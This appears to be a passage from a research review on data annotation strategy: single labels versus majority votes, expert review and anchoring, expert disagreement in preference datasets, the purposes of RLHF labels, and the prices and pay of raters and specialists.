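The main experiments drew labels from datasets that came with several human labels per item, so the mistakes and disagreements were real rather than simulated. The four tasks were to detect offensive posts, to decide whether one sentence follows from another, to classify the sentiment of a text, and to find the answer to a question in a news article. The three models ranged from a simple one that ignores word order to a language model with 750 million parameters. The simple model could not do question answering, which left 11 combinations of task and model.

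The scores below are averages over the models. For comparison, Chen and colleagues also trained on 12,000 items with the best available labels, which would have cost far more than the budget.

| Task | 12,000 × 1 | 4,000 × 3 | 10,000 × 1, then 1,000 relabeled | 12,000 best labels | Standard deviation between runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive posts | 81.5 | 80.4 | 81.6 | 82.0 | about 0.5 |
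| Does one sentence follow? | 58.7 | 56.9 | 59.1 | 59.6 | about 0.5 |
| Sentiment | 61.3 | 59.8 | 62.0 | 62.0 | about 1.5 |
| Question answering | 28.6 | 26.9 | 29.2 | 30.1 | about 4.5 |

Majority voting came last in all 11 combinations, and it also did worse than four more elaborate methods for training on noisy single labels. It trailed single labeling by only 1.1 to 1.8 points, and on two of the tasks, random variation between training runs could easily produce a difference of that size. The main evidence is that single labeling did better for every task and every model size.

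The reference column helps explain the result. Replacing all 12,000 single labels with the best ones gained only 0.5 to 1.5 points, so better labels could not add much on these tasks. Voting gave up two thirds of the items to get part of that gain. With noisier raters, better labels would help more, and the result might be closer.

### Relabeling only the doubtful items

The third plan did slightly better than single labeling on every task, by 0.1 to 0.7 points. To find the doubtful items, Chen and colleagues trained a model on the 10,000 single labels and stopped before it began to memorize them. They then picked the 1,000 items whose labels had the lowest probability under the model. In the sentiment task, 57% of these labels were wrong according to the reference.

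Choosing the right items to relabel was essential. With the mid-sized model, relabeling 1,000 random items gave lower scores on all four tasks than single labeling. An alternative selection method, which looked for items the model was unsure of throughout training, found real errors only 19% of the time and brought little or no benefit. The figure of 1,000 was a default, and on the sentiment task, labeling 8,000 items once and then relabeling 2,000 would have worked better.

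Sheng and colleagues had already found large gains from choosing which examples to relabel. They gave every example three labels and then bought more, two at a time, from labelers who were right 60% of the time (p = 0.6). Spreading the extra labels evenly gave an average accuracy of 73.7% over the 12 datasets. Giving them to the examples whose votes left the most doubt gave 76.4%, and giving them to the examples on which a set of trained models was least certain gave 78.8%. Combining the two criteria gave 79.5% and beat the even split on every dataset.

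How evenly the votes are split turned out to be a poor measure of doubt because it ignores the number of votes. A scheme that goes by the split will keep buying votes on an example split 600–400, although at a labeler accuracy of p = 0.6 the majority is almost certainly right. It will never return to an example with three matching votes, which at the same accuracy are all wrong 23% of the time. Sheng and colleagues instead calculated the probability that the majority would be overturned, which takes the number of votes into account. This gives a doubt of 0.31 for a 2–1 vote, 0.06 for a 3–0 vote, and practically zero for a 600–400 vote.

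In both studies, the extra votes came from the same kind of rater. If a model has learned a mistake that most raters make, it will assign high probability to the mistaken labels, and neither method will flag them.

### Labels for testing a model

Teams also use labels to test models. *Don't Label Twice* (Dorner and Hardt, 2024) proves that the best way to find out which of two classifiers is better is to collect a single label on as many items as the budget allows. For this purpose, the result contradicts the common view that test labels in particular should be accurate, which Lin and colleagues state in passing.

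Dorner and Hardt consider a team that can collect a fixed number of labels. The team gives each test item an odd number of votes, takes the majority, and picks the classifier that matches more of the resulting labels. They assume that raters are right more than half the time. Their theorem holds for any sufficiently large budget. For small budgets, they checked nearly five billion combinations of settings by computer and found no exception.

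The reasoning for test sets is similar to that for training. Only the items on which the two classifiers disagree help tell them apart. If one classifier is better by a margin ε and raters are right with probability p > 1/2, the expected gap on the test set is (2p − 1) × ε, so noise shrinks the gap but doesn't reverse it. Collecting three votes per item widens the gap by a factor of at most 1.5, whereas labeling three times as many items reduces the chance variation by a factor of √3, or about 1.73.

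For example, suppose two classifiers have true accuracies of 81% and 80%, raters are correct with probability p = 0.8, and the budget is 1,500 labels. If the classifiers' mistakes are independent, single labels on 1,500 items identify the better classifier about 66% of the time, and the majority of three labels on each of 500 items does so about 62% of the time. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, so reliably detecting a one-point difference takes a much larger test set.

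The theorem does not help a team that wants to know how accurate a classifier is. At p = 0.7, a classifier that is right on 90% of items will match a single label on 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 66% of them. One that is right on 80% will match 62%. Single labels therefore rank the two classifiers correctly but greatly understate their accuracy, and collecting more of them only makes the 66% estimate more precise. A team that knows p can recover the true accuracy, since (0.66 − 0.3) / 0.4 = 0.9. But if it wrongly believes that p is 0.75, the same calculation gives 0.82. To measure accuracy, the team needs correct labels, or at least a good estimate of how often its labels are wrong.

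Dorner and Hardt list a few exceptions. One, as with training, is the cost of preparing items. Another is label noise that favors the worse classifier, which is a real danger when the same raters label both the training and test data. If those raters favor irrelevant citations, a model that has learned to add them will score well for doing so.

### Spreading votes over a conversation

*Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (Wen, Zhang and Tan, 2026) studied a different use of labels. In its three collections of conversations, three people had labeled the emotion in each remark. The task was to predict the three labels for the next remark, given some of the labels for the current one.

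One study compared two ways of spending budgets of 0.5 to 2.5 votes per remark: spreading the votes as evenly as possible, or collecting three votes on some remarks and none on the rest. Even spreading gave better forecasts in all 15 combinations of budget and collection, and the difference was statistically significant in 14. At one vote per remark, the typical probability that forecasts gave the actual outcome was 41% higher with even spreading in one collection, 28% higher in another and 4% higher in the third.

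In a separate test on the same data, Wen and colleagues predicted one rater's label from the other raters' labels on the same remark. The second of these labels improved the prediction only about a third as much as the first.

This is weaker support for labeling new items than it may seem. The concentrated plan required forecasts from remarks with no votes, which lowered its score, whereas in training an unlabeled pair is just absent. Also, a policy that predicted where a vote would be most useful beat spreading votes evenly at all five budgets in two of the collections, though it did somewhat worse in the third.

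### What the experiments leave out

Most of these studies assume random error or simulate it. Sheng and colleagues, Lin and colleagues, and Khetan and colleagues (in two of their three experiments) generated wrong labels at random, though Sheng and colleagues expected real raters to make correlated mistakes. The experiments with real annotations don't settle how such mistakes affect the results, because their reference labels came largely from the same kind of people. If most annotators misread a type of sentence, the reference label is also wrong, and a model that repeats the mistake is scored as correct.

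Nearly all the tasks are also classification, with a short list of possible answers and one item per judgment. Preference pairs are similar in having only two possible answers, but the model has to turn those answers into a score for each response.

Few of the studies account for the price of better raters. Most compare one ordinary label with several. *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* (2024) is an exception, with budgets from $5 to $4,097 and weak labels at different prices. With a $17 budget, cutting the price of a weak label from 50 cents to one cent raised one training method's accuracy from 50%, no better than guessing, to 69%. With $4,097, the method reached 86% at either price.

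## What an expert reviewer adds

Extra votes and labels on new items both come from the same kind of rater, so they repeat any mistake that most raters make. An expert who checks the labels may catch such a mistake, but will also miss some errors and sometimes overturn a correct label.

### The effect of a review on accuracy

Let d be the share of wrong labels that the reviewer corrects, and f the share of right labels that the reviewer wrongly overturns. When the choice is simply A or B, overturning a wrong label always produces the right one, so

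accuracy after review = p(1 − f) + (1 − p)d

Suppose that d is 0.6 and f is 0.05, with p still at 0.7. The reviewer leaves 0.7 × 0.95 = 0.665 of all labels correct and fixes another 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18, so accuracy rises from 0.70 to 0.845. That is slightly better than the 0.837 from a majority of five votes.

Review improves the labels only if d/f is greater than p/(1 − p), where d is the reviewer's chance of correcting a wrong label, f is the chance of overturning a right one, and p is the raters' accuracy. At p = 0.7, d has to be more than about 2.3 times f. The required ratio rises with p because more accurate raters leave fewer errors to correct and more right labels that the reviewer could overturn. With d = 0.6 and f = 0.05, review makes the labels worse once raters are right more than 92.3% of the time.

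| Reviewer | p = 0.6 | p = 0.7 | p = 0.8 | p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrects 60% of errors, overturns 5% of right labels | 0.810 | 0.845 | 0.880 | 0.915 |
| Corrects 30% of errors, overturns 5% of right labels | 0.690 | 0.755 | 0.820 | 0.885 |
| Labels from scratch and is right 90% of the time | 0.900 | 0.900 | 0.900 | 0.900 |

The last row describes an expert who never sees the rater's choice. If this expert is right with probability q whatever the rater chose, then d = q and f = 1 − q, and the formula gives q for every value of p.

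Expert review helps most when raters share a mistake. In the earlier example with trapped pairs, no number of votes could raise accuracy above 0.85. A reviewer with d = 0.6 on every pair brings accuracy to 0.845, slightly better than nine votes. A reviewer who recognizes the trap and corrects 90% of the errors on the trapped pairs brings it to 0.876, above the limit for votes. If the reviewer mostly falls for the trap too, with d = 0.3 on those pairs, accuracy is 0.81, about the same as with five votes.

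Teams can easily count how many labels a reviewer changes, but this is a poor estimate of how many were wrong. In the running case the reviewer changes 21.5% of labels, and about one in six of those changes is a mistake. Treating 21.5% as the error rate would put the raters' accuracy at 78.5%. To measure d and f, a team has to mix labels it knows to be right or wrong into the reviewer's work. With a hundred planted errors, it could estimate d to within about ten percentage points.

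### How many errors reviewers catch

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 crowdworkers to check greenhouse gas figures from company reports. Each person saw ten tables, each with a statement such as "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI", and said whether the figure was correct. The researchers had written the "AI" answers themselves and planted errors in some, so they knew which were wrong.

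People caught 82% of mistyped figures and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category in the table. They caught 31% of figures that broke a written rule for what to count, although the rules were at the bottom of every screen. On one table the suggested figure was right, but seeing this took some knowledge of emissions accounting, and only 21% of people accepted it. In the formula's terms, f was 0.79 on that item. These reviewers were not experts, so the rates are for checkers who know no more than the person who made the label.

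Half the participants had to type in the correct value whenever they rejected a figure. This made them reject fewer figures, both correct and incorrect, so their overall accuracy was about the same as the others' (68% against 66%). Beck and colleagues suggest having one group judge the answers and another correct them. Reversing a choice between A and B takes no extra effort, but a reviewer who must also rewrite the rater's justification has the same reason to let a doubtful label pass. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants made no consistent difference. Participants who were skeptical of AI caught more errors and were more accurate overall, though they also rejected more correct answers.

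Survey organizations have long used this kind of checking, which they call dependent verification because the checker sees the first result. Lyberg, Eckman and colleagues (2012), in *Cognitive aspects of dependent verification in survey operations*, found that people who checked the coding of survey answers missed at least half of the errors. If a reviewer catches half of the errors (d = 0.5) and wrongly changes 5% of the correct labels (f = 0.05), accuracy in the running case is 0.815, between that of three votes and five.

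Commercial review may add even less. *Quality Assured* (Rädsch, Reinke and colleagues, 2024) compared labels before and after internal review at four annotation companies, which did not know they were part of an experiment. The task was to outline surgical instruments in video frames from operations. Experienced staff checked every image and changed whatever they thought necessary. With detailed instructions, the typical overlap between the outlines and the reference did not change at two of the companies and improved by less than 2% at the other two. With minimal instructions, review did not substantially improve the outlines either. Most of the serious errors, such as a missing instrument, remained.

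Better instructions helped far more than review did. Labelers who had the longest instructions (961 words with pictures) and no review did much better than labelers who had the shortest (168 words) and a review. Review did help with some difficult images, including underexposed ones and those in which instruments crossed. The reviewers were senior raters who used the same instructions as the labelers, so the study is weak evidence about specialists. The result also comes from outline drawing, where corrections are fiddly, and a preference label is quicker to change.

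### Seeing the label first

A reviewer who starts from someone else's answer tends to stay close to it, an effect psychologists call anchoring. An expert who would be right 92.3% of the time when working alone, but who approves 35% of the labels without really checking them, corrects 0.65 × 0.923 = 0.6 of the wrong labels and overturns 0.65 × 0.077 = 0.05 of the right ones. These are the values of d and f in the running case, so a reviewer who brings the labels to an accuracy of 0.845 may be an expert who could have produced labels at 0.923 from scratch.

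*Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations* (Berzak, Huang and colleagues, 2016) tested for anchoring among trained annotators. Five students with months of experience labeling grammar worked on 360 sentences. For each sentence, one student labeled every word from scratch and a second reviewed the result. Two others reviewed the output of two different parsers, which are programs that analyze grammar. The reviewers did not know whether a person or a program had made the labels, and they had to mark each label as approved or changed.

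Each parser matched about 82% of the reference labels that people had made alone. When the reference was made by correcting the parser's own output, one parser scored 89% and the other 88%, so reviewers had kept many parser choices that a person starting from scratch would not have made. The fifth student then ranked the competing labels without knowing their origin, and preferred the fully human ones in 57% to 64% of disagreements. That preference was 74% to 85% when a reviewer had approved a choice that only one parser made, and 52% to 58% when both parsers had made the same choice. Berzak and colleagues therefore suggest that people review labels on which several programs agree and label the rest from scratch.

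In *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026), annotators who saw a proposed category for an object in a photograph accepted it too readily, but labeling a random sample of objects without proposals took eleven annotators about twice as long. Review may still be the better choice. By the rule of thumb for noisy labels, a label with accuracy 0.845 is worth 0.48 correct ones and a label with accuracy 0.923 is worth 0.72. Two reviews would then be worth more for training a reward model than one label from scratch, before counting the cost of the two ordinary labels. That cost matters less when the price ratio k is high. *A Guide for Manual Annotation of Scientific Imagery* (2025) is less optimistic about the time saved, and warns that people avoid reviewing thoroughly because it can be almost as tedious as labeling.

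Vendors now use AI reviewers for routine checks, and these reviewers anchor too. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026), AI judges corrected 21.6% of the errors in one set of items when they worked without an earlier judgment, and 11.3% when the prompt included it. In another set, a judge labeled 167 items correctly on its own but switched to a wrong label on 17 of them when it was shown an earlier judgment. The two prompts also differed in other ways, so the earlier label may not explain the whole drop. Instructions to reason step by step raised both correction rates but left a gap of 14 percentage points between them.

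Suggestions can help annotators. In *Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media* (2021), annotators who received good suggestions were more accurate and more consistent than those who received none. They rejected about three in ten suggestions in both rounds, so they had not started approving everything. A suggestion helps when it is better than what the annotator would have chosen alone, but an ordinary rater's label is usually no better than what an expert reviewer would have chosen.

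Because blind labels are independent, they also let a team that knows the expert's accuracy estimate the rater's from how often their labels match, using the earlier formula for two groups of unequal accuracy. If the reviewer has seen the rater's choice, they will agree too often for this estimate to work. A team could get some of the benefits of both methods by having the expert choose before reading the rater's choice and justification, which may point to a broken link or a false claim that the expert overlooked.

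### Experts who discuss their disagreements

Experts miss things too, and a team can hire several. In *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards*, Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2017) compared a majority vote of three retina specialists with a discussion that continued until all three agreed. The specialists examined photographs of the back of the eye for damage from diabetes. They graded each photograph alone on a five-step scale, then met to discuss every image on which their grades differed. Three ophthalmologists, eye doctors without the specialists' extra training, graded the same images. Some cases were moderate or worse by the final consensus, and the table shows what share of them each grader had already caught.

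| Grader | Moderate-or-worse cases caught |
|---|---|
| Each retina specialist alone | 74.4%, 74.6%, 82.1% |
| Majority of the three specialists | 88.1% |
| Each ophthalmologist alone | 74.9%, 75.2%, 76.4% |
| Majority of the three ophthalmologists | 83.8% |

False alarms were rare for every grader. Taking a majority vote helped, but it still missed 25 of the 210 moderate-or-worse cases that the specialists identified through discussion. Discussion changed the majority's grade on 113 of the 1,813 gradable images (6%) and made it more severe in 97 of those. The majority had found no disease in 58 of the 125 cases that the consensus graded as mild.

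The specialists' majority went wrong mainly by overlooking disease, which discussion is well suited to fix. A specialist who is the only one to notice a tiny lesion loses the vote 2–1, but can persuade the others by pointing to it. Krause and colleagues also had a specialist work out why the ophthalmologists' majority differed from the consensus. Of the 193 differences, 69 came from missed microaneurysms, which are tiny bulges in the blood vessels, and 39 from confusing disease with marks such as dust on the lens. More votes would not have removed the errors caused by dust, because the same spot shows up in many photographs and can fool graders every time. The specialists also found that the standard definitions left gray areas between grades, and many disagreements disappeared once they agreed on more precise definitions.

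The study probably overstates the benefit of discussion. It measured accuracy against the consensus of the same three people, which made their discussion correct by definition, and a different panel might have reached other conclusions. The study does show that a vote among experts loses information that at least one of them could have supplied.

Full discussion takes far too much time for a large training set, and Krause and colleagues used it for only the 3,737 images they needed for tuning their grading software. The more than 1.6 million training images kept their ordinary grades. The finished software matched individual specialists, but it also had more and sharper training images than its predecessor, so the experiment doesn't show how much the discussed grades contributed. The discussed grades were more clearly useful for testing. Sharper images improved the software's score for detecting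 mild or worse disease by less than 1% when measured against the majority's grades, but raised it from 0.952 to 0.984 against the consensus, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The earlier advice to buy single labels for test sets assumes that errors are random, but here the majority probably missed the same faint lesions that the better software had learned to detect.

Some of this applies to preference pairs. If a response cites a source that doesn't exist or gets a chemical reaction wrong, an expert can point to the error as a specialist points to a lesion, and colleagues can check it, so discussion should work better than voting here too. If two answers differ mainly in tone or length, there is no clear error to point to. Three experts can still reach a consensus, but it may reflect who argued best or who was most senior. Even then, the discussion can expose a gap in the instructions and settle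 the question for later pairs.

### Do experts prefer different responses?

MultiPref, a public dataset, lets researchers compare experts with crowdworkers on the same preference pairs. It contains 10,461 pairs of responses from six models. Two crowdworkers and two screened experts labeled each pair on a five-point scale. Its creators assumed that raters within each group would not differ. In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) tested that assumption and found that the two experts disagreed on 50.1% of pairs.

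With only two raters in a group, such a split has no majority, so an analyst needs a rule for settling it, and the choice of rule matters a great deal. Jha recorded A if either rater had chosen A, otherwise B if either had chosen B, and a tie only if both had chosen a tie. If one expert chooses A and the other B, while both crowdworkers choose B, this rule records A for the experts and B for the crowd. The pair then counts as a reversal even though three of the four people chose B. Raters chose B 1.78 times as often as A over the whole dataset, so rules that favor A are especially distorting.

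| How to settle a split | Groups' labels differ | Groups name opposite winners | Models that change rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefer A, then B, then a tie | 44.9% | 29.8% | 0 of 6 |
| Prefer A, then a tie, then B | 49.8% | 16.8% | 4 of 6 |
| Prefer B, then a tie, then A | 36.6% | 9.4% | 0 of 6 |
| Call every split a tie | 41.2% | 2.5% | 0 of 6 |
| Use only pairs with no split | 23.6% | 9.2% | 0 of 6 |

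The last row is Jha's main result because it needs no rule. It covers the 2,885 pairs on which the two experts agreed with each other and so did the two crowdworkers. On 9.2% of these, about 265 pairs, the experts chose one response and the crowdworkers chose the other. Jha considers this a lower bound, since pairs without a split are probably easier. But the figure over all pairs could be from 2.5% to 29.8%, depending on the rule.

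The 9.2% is weaker evidence of a difference between experts and crowdworkers than it looks, because random error alone could produce it. If all four raters had the same accuracy of 0.8, chose only between A and B, and erred independently, the two groups would still name opposite winners on about 11% of the items where each group was unanimous. Comparing two separate pairs of crowdworkers would show how much of the difference is due to chance, but MultiPref has only two crowdworkers per item.

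Jha's second dataset gives a similar result. It comes from MT-Bench, a chatbot test for which the researchers who built it and the experts they recruited judged some of the same pairs. On 246 unanimous cases, the two groups chose opposite winners 8.5% of the time, nearly the same rate as experts and crowdworkers in MultiPref. Two well-qualified groups can therefore disagree about as often as experts and crowdworkers do.

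There is some evidence that experts and crowdworkers label differently. Jha had three AI judges label a sample of the MultiPref pairs, and all three agreed with the crowdworkers more often than with the experts, by 3.7 to 6.9 points. If the two groups were interchangeable, the judges should have matched both equally. Jha first thought the expert labels might be noisier, but then the gap should have been larger for the more consistent judges, and it was smaller. The judges' own training data may also have come mostly from crowdworkers, which Jha could not test. These results don't show which group was right, because MultiPref has no answers from outside the two groups.

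Experts may also disagree because the choice is close, not because one of them made a mistake. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) treats agreement between raters as a rough sign of how strong a preference is, so an even split marks a close call. The method trains a reward model on both the strength and the direction of each preference. In tests on artificial data, with simulated response times in place of agreement, it needed 61% to 83% as much data to match standard training. Replacing a 2–1 vote with a reviewer's single verdict loses this information unless the team also keeps the original votes.

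### Why the model rankings stayed the same

Despite disagreeing over single pairs, experts and crowdworkers ranked the six models in the same order. Reversals in both directions largely cancel out when averaged over thousands of pairs. But Jha shows that the rankings matched partly by luck. Switching from experts to crowdworkers moved each model's win rate by up to 2.8 points, and the two closest models were only 0.8 points apart. Those two models had a 38% chance of trading places. When Jha repeatedly drew random samples of pairs from the dataset and ranked the models again, at least one model changed position in 28% of the samples.

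With more models, the gaps between neighbors shrink. If the models are evenly spread over the same range of win rates, switching groups would have an 86% chance of changing at least one model's rank with ten models, and over 99.9% with twenty. This assumes that the shifts are independent and roughly follow a bell curve, and six models are too few to confirm this. Real rankings often have clusters of nearly equal models, which would make changes more likely.

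A reward model learns from individual pairs, so a stable ranking gives little assurance that the labels are good enough to train one. Jha expects the disagreement to harm training but did not test this.

### When an expert's label is more correct

Whether the experts or the crowdworkers were right depends on what the label is for. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three purposes. Under "extension", raters should choose as the developers would. Under "evidence", their labels help developers learn something that does not depend on the developers' opinion. Under "authority", raters have a right to decide how the system behaves, much as a jury or legislature does. Evidence can concern either a fact or a community's views, so there are four cases in practice.

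| Purpose of the label | Coyne's example | Whose label is more correct |
|---|---|---|
| Extension | Should the chatbot sound excited or neutral? | Whoever knows best what the developers want |
| Evidence of a fact | Is this medication dosage correct? | A specialist in the subject |
| Evidence of a community's views | Is it offensive to repeat words from popular songs? | No single rater; the share of a representative group counts |
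| Authority | Should the chatbot say who won the 2020 US election, or decline to answer? | No single rater; a representative group decides |

A specialist's knowledge generally makes the label more correct only in the second case. In the first, the right reviewer is a developer or a senior rater who has learned the developers' preferences, and either can overrule an ordinary rater without hesitation. The exception is when the developers simply want the chatbot to be accurate. A rater applying that preference should then go by the facts, so the specialist is again the better judge.

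In the third and fourth cases, expert review can do damage. If the aim is to learn what a community finds offensive, replacing the raters' answers with one person's verdict discards what the team wanted to measure. If the raters have the authority to decide, overruling them takes that authority away. Coyne argues that raters have this authority only if they are a random or representative sample of the public and the developers have accepted their right to decide. An ordinary team of vendor contractors doesn't meet the first condition, so most preference data that labs buy can serve only as an extension of the developers' judgment or as evidence.

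Early RLHF projects differed on this. OpenAI's InstructGPT was an example of extension. Its researchers wrote that the labelers were aligning the model to the researchers' own preferences, and they favored applicants who agreed with them. Coyne reads Anthropic's 2022 project as an example of evidence, because it let crowdworkers decide for themselves what "helpful" meant. On that reading, the Anthropic researchers who agreed with the crowdworkers on 63% of pairs were another group of raters, not the standard.

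Many labeling instructions leave the purpose open. The InstructGPT labelers had to make sure answers were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", and Coyne points out that a rater could take this as a question about company policy, personal opinion or public standards. Raters who answer different questions will disagree even when they are all careful. This may help explain the low agreement rates in preference data, and why two experts looking at the same pair differ half the time.

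A single overall preference usually combines judgments of several qualities. A chemist who compares two answers about a reaction judges the chemistry, clarity and tone at once, but has special knowledge only of the chemistry. Coyne recommends collecting a separate label for each quality from people suited to judge it. This costs more, and the team still has to decide how much each quality should count, as Coyne acknowledges. A cheaper option is to let the reviewer overturn a label only for a stated reason within their expertise, such as a factual error.

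Whether an overturned label counts toward d or f also depends on what the labels are for. Suppose raters prefer a short, readable explanation of a reaction, and the chemist overturns the label because the longer answer gives the full mechanism. For a chatbot that helps chemistry students, this is probably a correction and counts toward d. For one that answers the general public's questions, the short answer may have been better, in which case the same decision counts toward f.

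## What each option costs and where they break even

Even a correct expert review can be a poor use of the budget, because the same money could have bought several more ordinary labels. Which option is better depends on k, the ratio of the price of an expert review to the price of an ordinary label. Teams have little to estimate k from, because few vendors publish prices, and those that do rarely list prices for both a label and a review of that label.

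### What vendors publish

Scale AI is one of the few vendors to list a price for better workers. Its *Rapid FAQ* gives multipliers on a task's base cost that depend on how fluent the worker must be. For English, they are 1.00 for basic, 2.50 for intermediate and 7.00 for expert fluency. They apply to tasks created from October 10 of an unstated year, and the FAQ does not give the base cost.

These multipliers reflect the price of language skill. An "expert" in this table speaks excellent English but may be new to the job and know no chemistry, so 2.5 and 7 are only proxies for the price of a senior reviewer or a specialist. Higher fluency also adds proportionally much less to the price in other languages. The table lists two multipliers for each of 15 of them, and the higher one is always about 25% above the lower, such as 3.00 and 3.75 for Spanish or 20.00 and 25.00 for Japanese.

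Customers can also use Scale AI's software with their own staff. The first 200 labels a month are free, and each additional label costs 5 cents. This price covers only the software, so a team whose own chemists review the labels still has to add their salaries to the cost.

Amazon charged for crowd review both per object and per reviewer. AWS's *Amazon Augmented AI* gives the example of a company that has three people check each of 200,000 document pages, at $0.012 per person per page. The reviewers cost $7,200, and Amazon's own fee of two to three cents per page adds $5,000, for a total of $12,200. With one reviewer per page, the total would be $7,400, so three times as many reviews cost only 65% more. The fee works like the cost of preparing an item, because the customer pays it once per page however many people review it. Here it is about twice the price of a review, well above the ratio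 at which three votes start to outperform single labels at p = 0.7.

According to AWS, its labeling service assigned three workers to each object by default for most tasks and five for drawing boxes around things in pictures. AWS cautioned in *Using the Amazon Mechanical Turk Workforce* that extra workers might make no difference on simpler tasks.

Those crowd prices are no longer available. Amazon permanently closed Mechanical Turk on September 30, 2026, and Amazon Mechanical Turk's *Mechanical Turk is no longer available* (2026) confirms that Amazon's labeling and review services no longer offer its crowd workers either. Both services had already stopped taking new customers in July, as The Decoder's *Amazon sunsets Mechanical Turk, the original "Artificial Artificial Intelligence"* reported.

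AWS Marketplace's *Data Labeling Services by Objectways* offers general labeling at $6 an hour, billed in ten-second steps. Digital Divide Data's *What Should You Expect From an End-to-End RLHF Services Provider?* prices a general preference comparison at "well under a dollar to several dollars" and says legal, medical or financial comparisons can cost substantially more, without giving figures.

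Vendors gain from selling the more expensive tier, so their advice on which tier a team needs isn't neutral. Digital Divide Data, for example, warns against buying the cheapest rate per pair, and it sells managed projects staffed with domain specialists. But its suggestion to run a paid pilot on pairs with known answers before signing is sound, because the pilot gives the team its own estimates of each tier's accuracy, which price lists don't include.

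Researchers' reported costs are a better guide to the ordinary tier. In *Human or Synthetic?* (2026), Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues estimated that each human preference sample cost $1.30 to $1.55. The estimate counts only annotators' labor and is based on data collected in 2022, so it is a rough guide to the cost of commissioning such data. Simpler tasks cost less. In *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026), three crowd labels on one example cost £0.41 including platform fees, or about £0.14 each.

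AI labels cost even less. Banerjee and colleagues spent about one cent per pair on the helpfulness task, including the cost of generating the conversation and both responses. If a team uses an AI judge at that price as its "ordinary rater", k is about 130 when a human label costs $1.30 and close to 20 when a crowd label costs 14 pence.

### What raters and specialists earn

Pay is easier to find than prices. Google's contractor GlobalLogic employs "generalist raters" and better-paid "super raters" to judge the output of Google's AI products. *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)* (Casilli, 2025) reproduces a September 2025 Guardian article that reported starting pay of $16 an hour for generalists and $21 for super raters. A pay survey by the Alphabet Workers Union found $16.00 to $19.57 for generalists who had never been promoted and $20 to $30 for super raters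 in the same role. These ranges put k between about 1.0 and 1.9.

Pay within one tier also changes over time. According to Outlook Business' *Google's AI Moderators Fired for Demanding Better Pay, Trying to Unionise*, GlobalLogic's first super raters earned $28 to $32 an hour, while later ones, hired through other contractors, earned $18 to $22. The newer rate overlaps with what some generalists earn.

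Specialists cost far more. *The AI Training Rate Card*, a daily count of public listings by the job board AITraining.jobs, gave a median advertised rate of $90 an hour for mathematics and science roles open to US residents on December 4, 2026. For law, medicine and finance, the median ran from $24 at one platform to $300 at another. That category is broad, so the two platforms may be hiring for different jobs. In October 2026, recruiters were offering civil rights attorneys $400 an hour, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026).

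The table compares these rates with the generalist's $16. The lowest rate in the range is for a search-results rater's job that UNC Charlotte's *Content Reviewer* listed in early 2026.

| Role | Pay per hour | Ratio to $16 |
|---|---|---|
| Search-results rater, US, 2026 | $14 | 0.9 |
| Generalist rater, starting pay, 2025 | $16 | 1.0 |
| Super rater, starting pay, 2025 | $21 | 1.3 |
| Super rater hired in 2023 | $28–$32 | 1.8–2.0 |
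| Mathematics or science specialist, median, 2026 | $90 | 5.6 |
| Law, medicine or finance, highest-paying platform, 2026 | $300 | 19 |
| Civil rights attorney, 2026 | $400 | 25 |

The table lists advertised rates, which may differ from what people actually earned, and many of these jobs involve writing questions or grading rubrics rather than comparing responses. Still, the two kinds of expert seem to belong to different markets. A promoted rater costs up to twice as much as an ordinary one, and a specialist often costs more than five times as much.

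### From an hourly rate to a price per pair

The labor cost of one pair is

price per pair = hourly rate × minutes ÷ 60

At $16 an hour and five minutes per pair, each label costs $1.33, close to Banerjee and colleagues' estimate. Labeling times vary a lot, though. In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a project that built reward models, raters took between ten seconds and five minutes per pair.

Since k compares two prices per pair, it depends on minutes as well as pay:

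k = (expert's rate ÷ ordinary rate) × (expert's minutes ÷ ordinary minutes)

For a science specialist at $90 an hour, k is 5.6 if the specialist and the ordinary rater each need five minutes. It falls to 2.8 if the specialist only reviews the ordinary rater's label and does it in half the time. It rises to 11 if the specialist spends ten minutes looking up a reaction that the ordinary rater never questioned.

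Several costs come on top of labor:

- **Onboarding.** Raters read the instructions and practice on examples before they produce anything the team can use.
- **Rejected work.** The team usually pays for labels that it later throws away.
- **Vendor margin.** Mercor, which hires professionals to train AI models, passes about two thirds of its revenue to those contractors, as 茄子 (2026), in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*, relayed from a report by The Information. At that rate, a customer pays $1.50 for each dollar of wages.
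- **Management.** Someone has to write the rules, answer raters' questions and audit the results. Most of this cost is fixed, so it weighs most on small projects.

Suppose an ordinary rater gets two paid hours of onboarding and then labels 200 pairs at $1.33 each, of which the team keeps 80%. Wages come to $299 for 160 usable pairs, or $1.87 each, and the vendor's margin raises that to $2.80. A $90-an-hour specialist with the same onboarding, speed and rejection rate, but only 50 pairs to label, costs $20.80 per usable pair. That is 7.4 times as much, compared with 5.6 times without onboarding. Margin and rejection don't affect the ratio when they are the same for both, but onboarding raises it because specialists tend to have fewer pairs to spread it over.

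Rejection rates can also differ enough to reverse the comparison. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?*, Hartmann (2026) asked people whether "they" in Reddit comments referred to a group, nobody in particular or one specific person. Crowdworkers on Prolific earned £15 an hour and took about an hour to label 48 comments, or £0.31 per label. Hartmann reports this price as $40.98 per 100 labels. Seven local students, chosen for their good results in linguistics classes, cost $68.75 per 100, so k is about 1.7.

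Hartmann then discarded 23 of the 41 crowdworkers who had declared expertise in English, which raised the price to $93.33 per 100 usable labels and made the students cheaper. This strict filter removed everyone who did worse than chance on a few attention checks, and then the less accurate half of those who remained, which a team can only do if it already has the right answers. With nobody discarded, the crowd was cheaper per 100 correct labels, at $59.82 against $85.13 for the students. The students were right 80.8% of the time and the crowdworkers 68.5%, but with so few students the difference was not statistically significant.

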